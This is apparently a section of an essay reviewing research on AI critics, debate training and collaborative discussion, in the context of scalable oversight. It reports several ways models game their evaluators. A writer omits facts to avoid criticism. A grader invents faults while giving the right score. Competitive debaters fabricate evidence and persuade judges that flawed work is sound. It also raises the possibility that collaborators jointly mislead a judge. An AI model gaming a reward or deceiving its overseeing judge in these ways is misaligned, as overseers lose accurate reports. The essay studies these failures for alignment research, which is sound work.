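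A comparison using a smaller model shows how fault-finding can discourage a writer from saying things:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Critic with random fact-checking | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |
| Critic that does not learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Critic that learns | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

The fixed critic produced the highest share of correct facts, but partly by making the writer say less. Each statement gives a critic another possible target, so a writer rewarded only for avoiding faults can gain by leaving things out. Moulton noticed that vague theories have a similar advantage, because they are hard to refute with a counterexample. When the critic kept learning, the writer included more correct facts than before and still made far fewer errors.

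Wu and colleagues used the same approach for programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. With a fixed critic, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, as the programmer model adapted to it. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept learning. This supports the DeepMind team's conclusion that the critic has to learn over Arcadia Alignment's finding that an untrained critic provides nearly all the benefit.

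The method needs something like Wikipedia or a program test to settle each objection. When random labels replaced a reliable check, the writer became slightly less accurate than it was before training, as the table shows. In philosophy, a person could check whether a critic had quoted an author correctly or whether an inference was valid, but it would be much harder to check whether an objection was important.

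### Judging an answer and helping to improve it

A critic may correctly judge that an answer is wrong without being able to improve it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains critics to help with revision. One model answers a mathematics problem, the critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. The critic's reward depends partly on the revised answer, so training favours comments that lead to better revisions.

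Rewarding helpfulness alone did not work well. When critics received a reward of 1 for each correct final answer, they became too cautious and let too many mistakes stand. Rewarding them for the change in correctness had the same effect. The researchers then gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one. Critics became more aggressive and corrected more mistakes, but they also led the other model to abandon more right answers. Under each of these rules, critics got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other.

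The solution was to train the two skills in stages. Critics first earned rewards only for correctly judging whether an answer was right. They then earned rewards for correct revisions, plus a smaller reward for accurate judgments so that they would keep the first skill.

A 3-billion-parameter model reached 36.9% accuracy on a standard set of competition problems without a critic and 48.6% with a critic trained in both stages. Accuracy was 47.6% when the researchers skipped the first stage and 45.9% when they skipped the second. These differences are small, and on a second dataset skipping the first stage hurt slightly more than skipping the second. On the competition problems, accuracy reached 53.3% when the system used an answer key to decide which answers to revise, so failing to recognise mistakes still limited even the best critic.

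Critics can also earn a reward for a correct assessment while giving bad reasons for it. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that grades proofs can give a flawed proof the right score and still invent the faults it lists. The paper's remedy is a second model that checks whether those faults exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar check that rewards a grader for how closely its analysis agrees with an expert's.

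The grading system in AdvancedMathBench also favours fault-finding by design. It examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If each examination had a 30% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, eight independent examinations would catch the flaw 94% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the system would reject 34% of sound proofs. This may be acceptable when a false proof would do serious damage, but a discipline that judged all its work this way would lose many good ideas.

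### What should an opponent try to minimise?

Most theory about debate describes how ideal players would behave if they already knew how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters could learn the truth from verdicts alone. In their model, the debaters know what kinds of judge are possible but not which one they face. In each of T rounds, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question, an opponent argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. A wrong answer counts as a mistake by the proposer even if the judge accepts it.

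Minimizing the number of debates lost in the worst case is a useless goal for the opponent, although it seems natural for each player. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and has arguments that nobody could defeat, so the opponent loses all T rounds whatever it does. Every strategy is equally good by this standard, including one that lets wrong answers pass. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which such an opponent allows the proposer to be wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds on average.

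They propose minimising regret instead. The opponent's regret counts only the debates it lost but might have won. Let U be the number of rounds in which the proposer gave a right answer with an unbeatable argument. The proposer made no mistakes in those rounds, so

mistakes ≤ T − U

One player loses each round, so T equals the proposer's losses plus the opponent's. Substituting this gives

mistakes ≤ proposer's losses + (opponent's losses − U)

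The part in brackets is the opponent's regret. With a reliable judge, the proposer's regret equals its losses, so if both players keep their regret low, the proposer must make few mistakes. In the same example, players who minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

The opponent in that example contests every answer, which does no harm because the judge always accepts a right answer backed by an unbeatable argument. A real judge who accepts 90% of right answers, but only 60% after a baseless objection, does not meet this condition. The guarantee therefore depends on a kind of judge that the training experiments did not have.

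Even minimising regret can leave opponents with a weak guarantee. In another example, opponents may make T/2 mistakes over T rounds, whereas two cooperating debaters make at most one. Most questions in the example have an obvious answer, but the proposer must also guess a hidden detail to win the debate, so it can expect to lose half the time even when it is right. A worst-case objective then allows the proposer to lose just as often on a different, easy question by giving the wrong answer. The proposer could meet the same objective and still answer the easy question correctly after one mistake, so the example shows only that competition can fail to guarantee learning.

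A judge's mistakes can mislead debaters even when they cooperate. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after each guess, and k false labels cause roughly k extra mistakes over a long run. Debaters see only verdicts, so if they would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k × d. With d = 5 and k = 100, that is about 500 mistakes instead of about 100, ignoring constant factors. This result concerns worst cases in simple mathematical games, but it is another reason to doubt that a mostly reliable judge is good enough.

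### Competition against cooperation

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) compared three ways for models to discuss whether an AI's response contained an error. Competitive debaters argued for opposite answers, while consensus-seekers tried to agree. Collaborative debaters supplied missing evidence, conceded the other side's correct points, and looked for weaknesses in both sides' reasoning. One debater's model also served as the judge.

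The table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 combines the share of real errors that the judge found with the share of its accusations that were correct, and gives more weight to finding errors.

| Models (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
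| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration did far better than competition, but it beat the better model working alone by only 2 or 3 points, and in one pairing it did slightly worse than that model. Most of the difference between the two formats therefore came from competition making results worse. Competitive debaters made up evidence and overstated their claims. Consensus-seekers mostly repeated each other and dropped disagreements that would have helped the judge.

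Competition caused judges to miss more errors in these debates. One side had to argue that a response was sound even when it was not, and judges often believed that side. Assigning sides can therefore reward debaters for defending bad work as well as for attacking good work.

The formats differed in more than cooperation. The collaborative version also included automatic quotation checks, instructions for debaters to look for flaws in their own claims, and a rule to skip the discussion when the models already agreed. Skipping those cases also improved competitive debate, but it still did worse than the collaborative version.

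Chen and colleagues changed the models' instructions but did not train the models. Their mathematical argument for collaboration assumes that the debaters want to give the judge as much information about the truth as possible. Someone training debaters would have to find a way to reward that. If the reward again came from the judge's approval, two collaborators could learn to mislead the judge together.

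*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that collaborative debate did better than adversarial debate on a range of text and image tasks. These tasks had known answers, so the results measure how often models were right, not how well they combined ideas.

### Has anyone measured synthesis?

Some researchers use the word "synthesis" for something narrower than combining ideas. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025), a model produces a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis, and the "synthesis score" is the accuracy of the final answer. A model could therefore score well by ignoring the antithesis and repeating a thesis that was already right.

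Experiments on moral questions usually measure agreement. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had three models represent people with different interests in a dilemma. One illustration is whether a city should close two blocks to cars, which affects shopkeepers, residents, delivery drivers and disabled visitors. After the models stated their positions, replied to one another and restated their views, all three agreed in only 6% of cases. A moderator then wrote a proposal, asked for changes and revised it to address them. All three models accepted the revised version 95% of the time.

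The second figure shows that the models would accept a compromise, but not that the compromise was good. Language models may accept a proposal just because it mentions their objections. The procedure also made the moderator responsible for combining the positions, a job nobody had during the debate, and the improvement may have come from that. This would still be relevant here, because nobody has that job in ordinary AI debate.

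*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) looked at the values that models mentioned while debating everyday dilemmas. These values became 30% to 60% more similar when the models reached agreement and 6% to 17% more similar when they did not, though this doesn't necessarily mean the models' reasons got better.

Research planning is closer to building an answer. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) had models propose ideas, criticise them and revise them. A more varied group of critics made the final proposals more feasible. But the experiment did not compare hostile critics with cooperative ones, and GPT-4 was the only judge of quality.

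*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that researchers still mostly evaluate debate outcomes. Some study how claims and replies fit together, but the earlier work it reviews does not measure whether later speeches add anything new or return to earlier points.

The closest comparison is a study of people. In *Arguing to Agree*, Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015) had people discuss capital punishment, either to persuade their partner or to reach a consensus. Each person then wrote an essay defending their own opinion. Felton and Crowell (2017), in *The role of argumentative discourse goals in mitigating my-side bias*, report that seeking consensus with someone who disagreed reduced my-side bias, the tendency to ignore opposing views, more than trying to persuade them did.

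This evidence concerns a moral question with no agreed answer, and it measures how a discussion affects what people write afterwards. But taking account of an opposing view is only part of combining it with one's own. Most such research also involved adolescents and young adults, as Felton and Crowell acknowledge in a later comparison with more experienced arguers. Professional philosophers have had much more practice at answering objections and might respond differently.

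No published experiment appears to have compared the quality of answers from models trained to win philosophical debates with that of answers from models trained to work out a joint answer. Nor does any seem to have tested whether debate training makes a model better or worse at combining two partly right positions. Researchers could test both by training copies of one model in each way on the same questions, then asking philosophers to assess the answers without knowing which training produced them. The philosophers would need to watch for joint answers that seem balanced only because they avoid every difficult choice.
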